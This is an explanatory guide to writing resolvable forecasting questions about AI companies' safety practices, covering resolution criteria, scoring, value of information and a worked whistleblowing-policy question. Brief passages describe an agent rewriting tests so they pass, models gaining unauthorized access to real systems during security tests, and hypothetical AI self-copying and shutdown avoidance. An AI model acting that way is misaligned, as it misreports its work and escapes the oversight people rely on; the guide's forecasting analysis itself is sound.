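# Writing resolvable forecasting questions about AI safety practices

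## What makes a question resolvable, and why safety practices are hard to ask about

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with a probability and that someone later settles by rules written beforehand. Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and expert surveys all depend on such questions. Metaculus, one of the best-known platforms, puts them to thousands of people, combines the answers into a community forecast and scores each forecaster.

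A question is resolvable when its readers can agree, both before and after the event, on whether a given outcome would count. Metaculus' *FAQ* gives roughly this standard. Questions about the unemployment rate meet it easily because a statistics office publishes the figure every month. Questions about AI companies' safety practices are much harder to make resolvable. Many people want to know whether a company will test its models thoroughly for dangerous abilities, or would really stop training one that alarmed it, but "thoroughly", "dangerous" and "stop" all need definitions before anyone can assign a probability to the answer.

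### The parts of a question

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a public document that sets out how the company, which develops the Claude models, manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic revises it often. As an easy case that shows the parts of a resolvable question, suppose someone wants to know whether another revision will come in the first half of 2027.

| Part | What it holds | In the example |
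|---|---|---|
| Title | The question in one sentence | Will Anthropic publish a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy before July 1, 2027? |
| Background | Context for forecasters | The dates of earlier versions |
| Resolution criteria | The written rules that say which outcome counts as which answer | Yes if, after the question opens, Anthropic posts a policy with a higher version number than the one then in force; otherwise No |
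| Fine print | Details and edge cases | A corrected typo under the same number does not count; a successor under a new name does |
| Resolution source | The document, dataset or body that settles the matter | The policy's own changelog or, failing that, press reports |
| Opening date | When forecasting starts | January 4, 2027 |
| Closing date | The last moment to change a forecast | June 30, 2027 |
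| Resolution date | When the answer should be known | July 1, 2027 |

Only a question's resolution criteria, including the fine print, determine its answer. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract and does not use the background section to resolve a question, except in rare or older cases. A title that suggests more than the criteria cover will therefore mislead anyone who reads only the title. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* also discourage changes after a question opens, since people have already forecast on the old wording. The listed resolution date is often a guess and isn't binding, so the question's text has to state the deadline. In that text, "before July 1" means before July 1 begins in Coordinated Universal Time, and Metaculus prefers "before" to the vaguer "by".

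The example is a yes-or-no question. It could be rewritten to have a number (how many versions will Anthropic publish in 2027?) or a date (when will the next one appear?) as its answer. It could also become a question group, which applies one question, with the same criteria, to several dates or to several companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each member of a group resolves separately and gets its own score, and the probabilities need not add up to 100%, because all three companies might revise their policies or none might. Multiple choice fits better if exactly one option must come true, as with "which of the three will revise first?" plus an option for none.

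### Scores, and questions that earn none

The usual measure of accuracy for yes/no questions is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The score's main virtue, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, is that forecasters do best by reporting what they actually believe. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, average 0.086 on ForecastBench, a benchmark the three authors help to run.

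Some questions close without an answer, and forecasts on them are not scored. Metaculus called all such cases "Ambiguous" until April 2023. It now resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question gives no way to apply them. A question about the average price of a ransomware kit in 2022 resolved as Ambiguous because Microsoft's yearly report no longer included the figure. The question "When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?" could not be resolved because researchers define ignition differently depending on the fusion method and on what they count as energy going in and coming out.

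A subtler fault is that a question can resolve Yes but has no practical way to resolve No. Metaculus once asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. One credible news report would have been enough for a Yes, but a No would have required proof that no such loss had happened anywhere. Metaculus says such a question should be annulled even if the event occurs. Otherwise, experienced forecasters learn that the question will either resolve Yes or go unscored, so they can forecast 99% without risking a bad score. The question "Will an AI company conceal a serious safety incident?" has the same fault.

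### The clairvoyance test

A question passes the clairvoyance test if a person who can see the future could answer it without further definitions. The test, which Metaculus credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock, catches many bad questions before anyone forecasts on them.

Metaculus's list of failures includes a question about AI, "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Suppose the clairvoyant foresees an AI agent that is told to make a program pass its tests and rewrites the tests instead. Even after watching the whole episode and reading every log, she can't say whether the agent had a goal of its own or whether its developers supplied the goal by rewarding passed tests during training. She would need a definition of a goal and of what it means to supply one. Metaculus recommends replacing a question like this with several narrower ones. For "Will the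 US decline as a world power?" it suggests asking about the country's rank in the International Monetary Fund's GDP tables, the dollar's place among reserve currencies, and whether public debt will pass 200% of GDP. Each of these questions has an answer, although none is equivalent to asking about decline.

A question can pass the test and still be hard to resolve, because the person resolving it is not clairvoyant. Metaculus asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. A clairvoyant could have counted the troops, but Metaculus had only public reports. These made it clear that some troops had entered and probable that more than 100 had, so Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous. A question therefore needs clear terms and evidence the resolver can get, and questions about AI safety are short on both.

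### How two readings spoil one forecast

Annulment at least tells everyone that something went wrong. An ambiguous question does its damage earlier, while it is still open.

In August 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, held back some of its work after finding that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused two weeks of one kind of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and kept its largest planned run on hold. The answer to "Did OpenAI pause training?" is yes if a delay to a single run counts, but no if only a halt to all training does.

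Now take a question that asks whether OpenAI will pause training over safety concerns in 2027 and leaves "pause" undefined. A forecaster gives the strict reading a 5% chance of coming true and the loose reading 80%. She also thinks it 60% likely that the resolver, whoever declares the answer, will apply the strict reading, and 40% likely that it will be the loose one. Her honest forecast is

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.03 + 0.32 = 35%.

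The forecaster's 35% averages her probabilities under two readings of the question. It is seven times too high for a reader who cares about a full halt at OpenAI, and less than half the right number for one who cares about smaller delays. The forecast can also change when her expectations about OpenAI haven't. If a moderator's comment persuades her that the loose reading is now 60% likely, her answer rises to 50%.

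Ambiguous wording also makes forecasts less accurate. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability of p can expect a Brier score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.2275 at 35%. If she had known which reading would apply, she would have said either 5% or 80%, and her expected score would have averaged 0.0925. The missing definition alone worsens her expected score by 0.135. That is more than the superforecasters' average score on ForecastBench, though the comparison is rough because that benchmark adjusts its scores for difficulty.

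All this assumes that forecasters notice both readings, but many will see only one. Metaculus bases its community forecast on the median, with more weight on recent forecasts. Ignoring the weights, if 60 people out of 100 read the question strictly and say 5%, while 40 read it loosely and say 80%, the median is 5% and does not show the disagreement. If eleven of the strict readers then change their minds about the wording, the median rises to 80%. If the resolver applies the loose reading and the answer is Yes, everyone who stayed at 5% scores about 0.90, close to the worst possible, even though their interpretation was reasonable.

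### Safety frameworks

Many questions about safety practice depend on a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards they trigger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", it requires safeguards even during development. METR, the research group that introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, compares those of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most include capability thresholds, protection against theft of the model, and conditions for halting release or development. Anthropic still describes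 its policy as voluntary, but a California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

### Why safety practice resists the question writer

*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list of candidate questions for forecasting platforms, marks those that look like forecasting questions but may be impossible or too difficult to resolve. For these it suggests paying a forecasting group for its opinion. For other questions that lack a resolution source, it proposes a "resolution council" that would decide by judgment. Safety practices are hard to ask about because they are mostly private, companies describe their own, the vocabulary keeps changing, and there are few companies to observe.

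Privacy can make it impossible to resolve even a simple question, such as whether a team exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks, the month before. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Someone resolving a question about the team would have had conflicting accounts from the newspaper and the company, and no organization chart to consult. Sometimes the answer is written down but not public. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models with some passages redacted. Its policy guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees, and outside reviewers see nearly all of it but must keep it confidential.

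Most of what the public does learn comes from the companies, which set the thresholds, run the tests and announce the results. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had critical capabilities. On September 1, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. A question asking whether an OpenAI model would "reach Critical" before September 1 would resolve No if only a firm declaration counted, and Yes if it were enough that OpenAI could not rule it out. Read literally, the question depends on what Astra could do in August, and the public had only OpenAI's account of that.

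A milder case is Anthropic's goal, set in February 2026, of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people for such discoveries. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* list the goal as completed on October 6, almost three months early. That may well be right, but a question about whether Anthropic would meet the goal would in practice have been resolved by whether Anthropic said it had. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organization GovAI, welcomes the company's new roadmap and risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting. Anthropic now plans outside reviews with published findings, which should help somewhat.

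The terms that a question relies on can also change. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had four risk levels, from Low to Critical. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped distinguishing Low from Medium and stopped testing specifically for persuasion. Its recent models had already reached Medium in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A question written in 2024 about OpenAI's next persuasion rating would have had no rating to refer to. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the removal of the lower levels as a loss because they gave outsiders a scale for comparing models. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, so "OpenAI's safety framework" could now mean either document.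 By August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Its best-known term, the AI Safety Level or ASL, at first referred both to models and to sets of safeguards, but since October 2024 has referred only to safeguards. The company has also struggled to define what would count as AI dramatically speeding up AI research. It revised that threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly accelerate the work but overall progress stays flat because other factors slow it down. Anthropic writes in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Question writers outside the company have to find the same edge cases without access to Anthropic's data.

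The small number of companies limits what anyone can learn from past cases. When METR counted in December 2025, twenty companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, first made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and twelve of them had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and two more, IBM and Samsung, whose documents cover something narrower. If one of the twelve companies changes its policy, any percentage calculated across them can shift by more than eight points. Rare events provide even fewer cases. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at Critical, so a forecaster asked in September 2026 about the next one had only one case to reason from.

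## Choosing an outcome worth forecasting

Before drafting any criteria, a question writer should work out whose mind the answer would change, about what, and by how much. Some questions are easy to resolve but not worth asking. One example is whether Anthropic will publish a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the first half of 2027. Anthropic revises the policy so often that few people would doubt it will, and a new version would hardly change anyone's opinion of how careful the company is.

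### Value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better someone can expect to choose after learning something. The expected size of the change in a belief one cares about is a simpler measure, and it is enough for comparing forecasting questions. A question writer can calculate it by estimating what the belief would be after a Yes and after a No, then averaging the sizes of the two changes, weighted by the chance of each answer.

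Suppose a forecaster worries that an AI company cuts its safety tests short to meet release dates, and thinks this 20% likely. She considers asking whether the company will release a major model in 2027 without publishing the results of its dangerous-capability tests the same day. She gives a Yes a 50% chance if her worry is true and 10% if it is false, so the overall chance of a Yes is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18%.

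By Bayes' rule, a Yes would raise her belief to 0.10 / 0.18, or about 56%. A No would lower it to 0.10 / 0.82, or about 12%. The expected shift is

0.18 × 35.6 + 0.82 × 7.8 = 12.8 percentage points.

She also considers asking whether the company will publicly admit in 2027 that it skipped tests it had promised. Companies rarely admit this, so she puts the chance at 1% if her worry is true and 0.1% if it is false.

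| | Release without same-day results | Public admission |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of Yes if the worry is true | 50% | 1% |
| Chance of Yes if the worry is false | 10% | 0.1% |
| Overall chance of Yes | 18% | 0.28% |
| Her belief after a Yes | 56% | 71% |
| Her belief after a No | 12% | 19.9% |
| Expected shift | 12.8 points | 0.3 points |

An admission would be the stronger evidence of the two, but it almost certainly won't come, and its absence would barely change the forecaster's belief. The average shift in her belief is 2p(1 − p) × |a − b|, where p is her prior belief and a and b are the chances of a Yes if the worry is true or false. The shift therefore depends on the difference between a and b, which is 40 points for the release question and 0.9 for the admission question, even though the ratio between them is larger for the admission. A forecaster who is nearly certain should also expect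 her belief to move little. If she had started at 1% instead of 20%, the release question would shift her belief by only 0.8 points on average.

All these inputs are guesses, but even rough guesses are enough to distinguish a question worth 13 points from one worth 0.3.

### Pauses and joint statements

Several Metaculus questions about AI companies holding back look more like the admission question than the release question. One of them, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. Metaculus resolved all three parts No in January 2025.

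Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* (2024), a question from March 2024, would resolve yes if at least one of the three companies announced before January 1, 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size. The company had to cite safety reasons, but the pause could be of any length. These criteria appear in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market. Metaculus forecasters gave such an announcement a 2.5% chance in June 2025 and 0.1% by October.

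The third question, Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), was about whether the labs would jointly commit before 2026 to constrain their AI's capabilities. According to Manifold's copy of the question, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind counted as frontier labs when it opened in spring 2023, and others could qualify by training with enough computing power. The forecast on Metaculus fell from 10% to 0.5% as the deadline approached, and the question resolved No.

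We can estimate how much it was worth to know whether the labs would issue the joint statement, because Metaculus paired that question with one about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, will arrive. On Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026*, fifteen forecasters put AGI in May 2030 if the labs issued the statement and in April 2028 if they did not. Despite this two-year difference, learning the answer would have shifted the expected date by only about four and a half months on average when a Yes had a 10% chance, and by about a week when it had a 0.5% chance.

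In the summer of 2026, companies began to pause. OpenAI halted for two weeks in August, and Anthropic then announced that it had paused some training after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) calls Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal such a step. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models by reward, for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August.

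Even with a later deadline, the Metaculus question on large training runs might not have resolved Yes for either pause. Anthropic stopped some environments and kept others going. OpenAI stopped one type of training on its latest models, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes smaller-scale training that continued while the largest planned run was on hold. A strict resolver would say that neither company had paused "all training runs above a certain size", but a looser one could say that holding back the single largest run is enough, since the question doesn't specify the size. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) summarizes the two companies' measures by saying that neither was stopping.

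The joint-statement question would have been even harder to resolve a year later. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but it doesn't commit any company to anything. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12, leaders from Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed a slower pace in separate posts within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz doubted that they agreed on what "slow" meant. Later that month, the heads of several companies jointly signed a pledge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, they promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and to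 keep the models from hacking into other systems. These controls restrict what the models do more than what they are able to do, but a lenient resolver might have accepted the pledge.

Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events, has a contract that is much easier to satisfy. *AIPAUSE* pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. OpenAI's August pause fits that wording. Arguably, so does Anthropic's decision to freeze all changes to its training environments for a month in April 2026 while it repaired them. If routine repairs can produce a Yes, a Yes is likely whether or not a company would make a major sacrifice for safety, and the difference between a and b shrinks again.

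A more informative pause question would have a threshold between these extremes. A question group could ask whether any of the companies will announce a safety-related pause in training an unreleased model that lasts at least one week, one month or three months. OpenAI's two-week pause would have met only the first threshold. People who disagree about whether companies pause mainly for show would probably give similar forecasts for one week but quite different ones for three months.

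### Why ask about things that probably won't happen

Questions about unlikely events can still be worth asking, because forecasts record what people expected at the time, which is hard to reconstruct afterward. On June 3, 2026, about eleven weeks before OpenAI announced its pause, ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027* (2026) listed the Kalshi contract at 10%. Without that figure, people could easily claim later that everyone had expected the pauses. It is a weak record, though, because traders had traded only about $5,000 on the contract in total, and $4 in the previous day.

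A surprise would also change the forecast a lot. In the worked example, a public admission would move the forecaster from 20% to 71%, a larger shift than the release question could produce. She may also have badly misjudged the probabilities behind her estimate of the question's value. If the true chances of an admission were 10% and 1%, the expected shift would be 2.9 points, ten times what she calculated.

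Questions about unlikely events, however, are a poor way to find out who forecasts well. When such an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 2.5% gets a Brier score of 0.0006 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.000001, a difference too small to matter in any average. A few such questions make sense as alarms, but organizers would learn very little from a tournament made up mostly of them, even after running it for years.

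### Searching for questions that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to try to find the most informative questions about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were concerned about AI, most of them safety researchers. At the start, the median probability they gave that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, was 0.1% among the skeptics and 25% among the concerned participants.

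In this format, called an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. Participants debated online and in one-on-one video calls, where each had to summarize the other's views. They and the researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and shift opinions about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and developed the most promising into four more rigorous questions on which participants spent about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the chance of a Yes and the chance of catastrophe given a Yes. The researchers used those answers to calculate the chance of catastrophe given a No.

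Rosenberg and colleagues then scored the questions by their value of information, both directly and as a share of the maximum, which is what someone would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. They use a logarithmic scale because they consider a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. In one of their examples, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She would raise her estimate to 28% after a Yes, which she considers 35% likely, and lower it to 15.7% after a No. That question captures only 2.08% of the maximum, even though the answer would move her estimate by 5.6 percentage points on average. On the same scale, the release question in the worked example would capture about 14.5% and the admission question about 0.35%.

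Their other score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people can expect their estimates to be once they know the answer. If Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would move to 90% after a Yes and to almost zero after a No, the answer would settle nearly all of their disagreement.

No question in the project came close to that. The best one would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. It was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a project with similar aims would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down in the real world. Skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, which would raise their median estimate of the risk tenfold,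 to 1%. The concerned group would be reassured if years passed without such a finding.

The effect is so small partly because the beliefs a person might hold after learning an answer must average out to the one they hold now. A skeptic at 0.1% therefore cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. Much could also change in the seventy years between 2030 and 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if one question could settle most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

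Some popular topics had no value for the median participant in either group. One was whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030. The concerned group thought this 80% likely and the skeptics 10%, but the answer would not have changed the typical estimate of catastrophe risk in either group. So disagreement about a question is a bad guide to its value. A question about an enforced international pause of at least six months was more like the pause questions on Metaculus. A Yes would have cut the concerned group's median estimate from about 22% to 9%, but they thought it only 5% likely, and the question's value was only 0.27% of the maximum.

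These rankings deserve some caution because each group had only eleven people, who had ten minutes for most forecasts. The rankings can also be unstable. Participants answered the METR question twice, with slightly different wording, and their forecasts changed. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median chance of a Yes was 40%, and their estimate of catastrophe after a No was 12%. In the hour-long version, the figures were 25% and about 23%. Rosenberg and colleagues regard only a few of the rankings as robust. The method seems good enough to weed out uninformative questions, but not to choose between two decent ones.

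### Precision against importance

The questions people most want answered are often the hardest to make precise. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, rates its questions from one to three stars for importance. It gives one star to a question about when a model will get a perfect score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI. It gives three stars to a question about the chance that the first model trained with at least ten times GPT-4's computing power will send unauthorized copies of itself across the internet, but marks that question as possibly unresolvable. However, it marks some other three-star questions, such as one about the computing power used in the largest training run, as suitable for tournaments, though a council would have to estimate the answer.

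Supporters of precision can point out that a vague question, like the one with the undefined "pause" at OpenAI, is not really a way to get the important answer people want from it. Precise questions also produce a track record. If someone accurately forecasts published test results, that is at least some reason to trust their opinions on matters nobody can resolve.

The case for importance is that making a question precise can remove what people cared about. Both groups in the institute's project thought it mattered whether AI systems show instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things like resources and survival whatever their final goals are. One question tried to measure this by asking whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples in different domains by 2030. It had zero value for the median participant in both groups. One participant thought such examples would be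 easy to produce. Another complained that the question was still too imprecise, because everything depended on who judged what counted as a demonstration. The METR question addressed some of the same concerns and did far better, probably because it required a specialist organization to reach a conclusion about abilities that are dangerous in themselves.

A precise question can also mean different things to people with different expectations. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that, given a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI imagines an alarming event, while a skeptic imagines an incident that only technically meets the criteria. Both then estimate honestly how much a Yes would matter, but they are judging different events.

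One way to keep an important question resolvable is to let named people make the judgment. The concerned group's most informative question for 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimate of the risk of catastrophe had halved. The answer is easy to check, but it shows only that the researchers changed their minds, not why. The question also had no value for the median skeptic, who trusted other experts.

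When a question is too broad, Metaculus usually replaces it with several narrow ones. "Will AI companies slow down when safety requires it?" could become separate questions about whether a company pauses training for at least a month, delays a finished model while citing a failed safety test, or signs a commitment with a rival that limits the size of training runs. Each narrow question leaves out much of the original concern, but a company that only wants to look careful would find it harder to make all of them resolve Yes than any one of them.

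Extra questions add less when their answers are closely related. In the worked example, a second question with the same probabilities as the release question would raise the expected shift from 13 points to 18 if the two answers were independent given the truth about the company. If the second answer always matched the first, it would add nothing. Pauses, delays and joint commitments probably tend to come together, since one frightening incident can cause all of them, as in the summer of 2026. The institute did not ask its participants how they would respond to several answers at once, so its results cannot show how much a set of questions adds. A weighted index can combine the answers into one number, but someone has to choose the weights, and a set of narrow questions may still not answer the broad one if companies slow down, or fail to, in a way nobody thought to ask about.

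## Turning a concern into resolution criteria

Once a question writer knows what she wants to learn, she has to turn it into rules that a stranger could apply. Metaculus gives advice on this in its writing guide, and its *Question Approval Checklist* sets out what moderators should check before approving a question. Most of the advice fits into eight steps, though neither document prescribes an order.

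| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. State the concern in a sentence or two | A precise question about the wrong thing |
| 2. Pick an observable act | Arguments about motives and attitudes |
| 3. Define each term | Two readers forecasting different events |
| 4. Set the threshold | An answer that is nearly certain from the start |
| 5. Name the actors | Arguments over whether a parent company or successor counts |
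| 6. List edge cases, with a ruling on each | A resolver making up rules after the event |
| 7. Add a fallback | Annulment because a source has disappeared |
| 8. Match the title to the criteria | Wrong forecasts from people who read only the title |

### Five drafts of one question

Company X is an invented American frontier developer that has never published a whistleblowing policy. Suppose the writer starts with "Will Company X take whistleblowing seriously?" Even a clairvoyant couldn't answer that, because "seriously" describes an attitude. So she identifies her underlying worry, which is that an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may have nobody to tell except the managers who want to release it. She can then focus on where a report can go and leave lawsuits and rewards for whistleblowers to other questions.

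Her second draft is "Will Company X's chief executive promise to protect whistleblowers in 2027?" A promise is observable, but the checklist warns against questions that depend on a person or group saying particular words. One of its examples of a poor question is when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election would concede. People under pressure to say something often choose vague or softened words, and forecasters then argue about whether the words count. Company X's chief executive might write that he "always wants to hear from colleagues", and readers would disagree about whether that is a promise.

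Questions that depend on exact words have a different problem, because the speaker can say those words with no effort. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* column on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes an earnings call at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The chief executive mentioned a prediction market on what the company would say during the call, then read out five words, including "Bitcoin" and "Web3", to make sure they were said. Questions about wording also seem to cause more disputes. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studied 802,863 resolved markets on Polymarket, one of the largest sites for betting on events. Among markets for which dispute records were available, users formally challenged 0.31% overall, but 1.64% of those about whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a keyword.

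Under the checklist, questions should depend on concrete actions or information unless they use formal or well-defined terms. A company policy also consists of words, but a question about it can depend on what the policy allows employees to do. The third draft is therefore "Will Company X publish a whistleblowing policy before January 1, 2028?" It resolves Yes if the company posts a policy explaining how employees can report misconduct.

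That draft is clear, but it would resolve Yes if Company X opened a hotline for expense fraud. It would also resolve Yes if the policy told engineers to take safety concerns to their managers, the practice the writer is worried about. The company could also publish a good policy in March and withdraw it in June.

To fix these faults, she has to define her terms and choose a threshold. If any route around an employee's own manager counts, a note about the human resources department would satisfy the question, and most forecasters will say 95%. Most will say 1% if the policy must give an outside body the power to block a release. She expects more disagreement about a route to someone who doesn't answer to the chief executive. She also decides to ask about the policy in force on a single day, so that a policy withdrawn in June won't count.

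Her fourth draft is "Will Company X have a published policy on December 31, 2027, that lets employees report AI safety concerns outside their management chain?" She defines a safety concern as one about harm to the public from the company's AI models, and the management chain as an employee's manager and everyone above that manager, up to the chief executive. She then imagines outcomes that would only just count or just miss, as Metaculus' guide recommends.

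She finds several problems. Under her definition, the head of human resources is outside an engineer's management chain but reports to the chief executive, who is at the top of it. An outside firm might run a hotline and forward every report to the company's lawyers. The policy might only remind employees that they can contact a regulator, which they could do anyway. It might cover only one office, or belong to a parent company. The website might be down on December 31. She deals with all of these in the fifth draft.

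| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | Will Company X have a published policy on December 31, 2027, that lets employees report AI safety concerns outside their management chain, to its board or an independent body? |
| Resolution criteria | Yes if, at 12:00 UTC on December 31, 2027, Company X's public website carries a policy, then in force, that (a) covers concerns about harm to the public from its AI models, (b) applies to all its full-time US employees, and (c) lets them take such concerns directly to the board, a board committee or an independent outside body, without going through a manager. Otherwise No. |
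| Actors | A parent company's policy counts if it covers Company X's staff. If another company takes over Company X's model training, the question applies to that company. |
| What counts | A pilot program in force on the date; a policy that the law requires; a policy that never uses the word "whistleblowing"; a board that includes the chief executive |
| What doesn't count | A route to human resources or the legal department; an outside hotline that only forwards reports to them; a reminder that employees may contact regulators; a leaked or internal policy |
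| Fallback | If the website is unavailable, the latest archived copy from December 2027, then press reports that quote the policy. If none of these shows a qualifying policy, No. |

The title is longer because the fourth draft's title would have misled people. Anyone who read only "outside their management chain" would have expected a route to human resources to count.

Under the Metaculus checklist, a question is about the true answer, not what a particular source publishes, unless the author stresses otherwise. If Company X has an excellent policy that only its staff can read, the question could therefore resolve Yes. The writer wants it to resolve No in that case, so she has to state that internal policies don't count.

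A resolver could probably settle the fifth draft in a few minutes, well within Metaculus' limit of about fifteen minutes of staff effort. Metaculus rejects questions that would take longer unless they are among the most important. The fifth draft still doesn't cover everything the writer cares about. Company X could publish an excellent policy and then punish an engineer for using it, and the writer would need a separate question to cover that.

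### Common failures

*Best practices for question writing*, a guide from the forecasting project Parallel Forecast, describes six ways questions about technology can fail to capture the uncertainty that matters. The examples in this table apply them to AI safety.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A term has several meanings | "Will the company keep humans in control of its AI agents?" leaves "control" open |
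| Underspecification | The criteria don't cover some possible outcomes | "Will an outside tester find the model safe?" has no answer if the tester clears it on biology but not on hacking |
| Spurious resolution | An event fits the wording but not the intention | "Will the company delay a model for safety reasons?" resolves Yes after a two-day delay to fix a profanity filter |
| Trivial pathway | The answer depends mainly on an unrelated cause | "Will any model pass this sabotage test by 2028?" depends on whether anyone still runs the test |
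| Failed parameter tuning | A badly chosen number removes the interesting uncertainty | "Will 100% of the company's 2027 models have safety reports?" resolves No because of one minor update |
| Poor incentives | The best-scoring forecast differs from the honest one | "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" never rewards anyone for being right about a Yes |

Trivial pathways are easy to miss because a question can have one even when its criteria are clear. The guide's example is a question about when an AI without hardcoded knowledge will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human. Few people were entering the game's yearly AI competition, so the answer depended mostly on whether a capable team would try. The fifth draft about Company X has a similar weakness. If a new law forced every developer to publish a reporting policy, forecasts would mostly reflect expectations about the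 legislature. The writer can accept that if she cares about whether engineers have somewhere to report concerns. If she wants to learn about the company's priorities, she should exclude policies that the law requires.

The extinction question encourages forecasts that are too low because forecasters receive a score only if humanity survives. Someone who believes the risk is 20% will score best by giving the lowest number the platform allows. Questions that can resolve Yes but never No, like the one about a concealed safety incident, encourage forecasts that are too high.

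*Types of specification problems in forecasting*, which Juan Gil wrote as a visiting fellow at the research organization Rethink Priorities, gives a shorter list. It divides bad questions into ambiguous, misaligned and uncompelling ones. Gil's "ambiguous" covers both ambiguity and underspecification in Parallel Forecast's list. His "misaligned" means that the criteria diverge from what the asker cares about, which covers spurious resolutions and trivial pathways. A badly tuned number can make a question misaligned or uncompelling. Gil deliberately leaves out scoring incentives, including the extinction problem. Parallel Forecast's list has no category for questions that are clear and relevant but too boring to attract forecasters. A question about a company's reporting policy could easily have this problem on a site like Metaculus, where people forecast largely out of interest.

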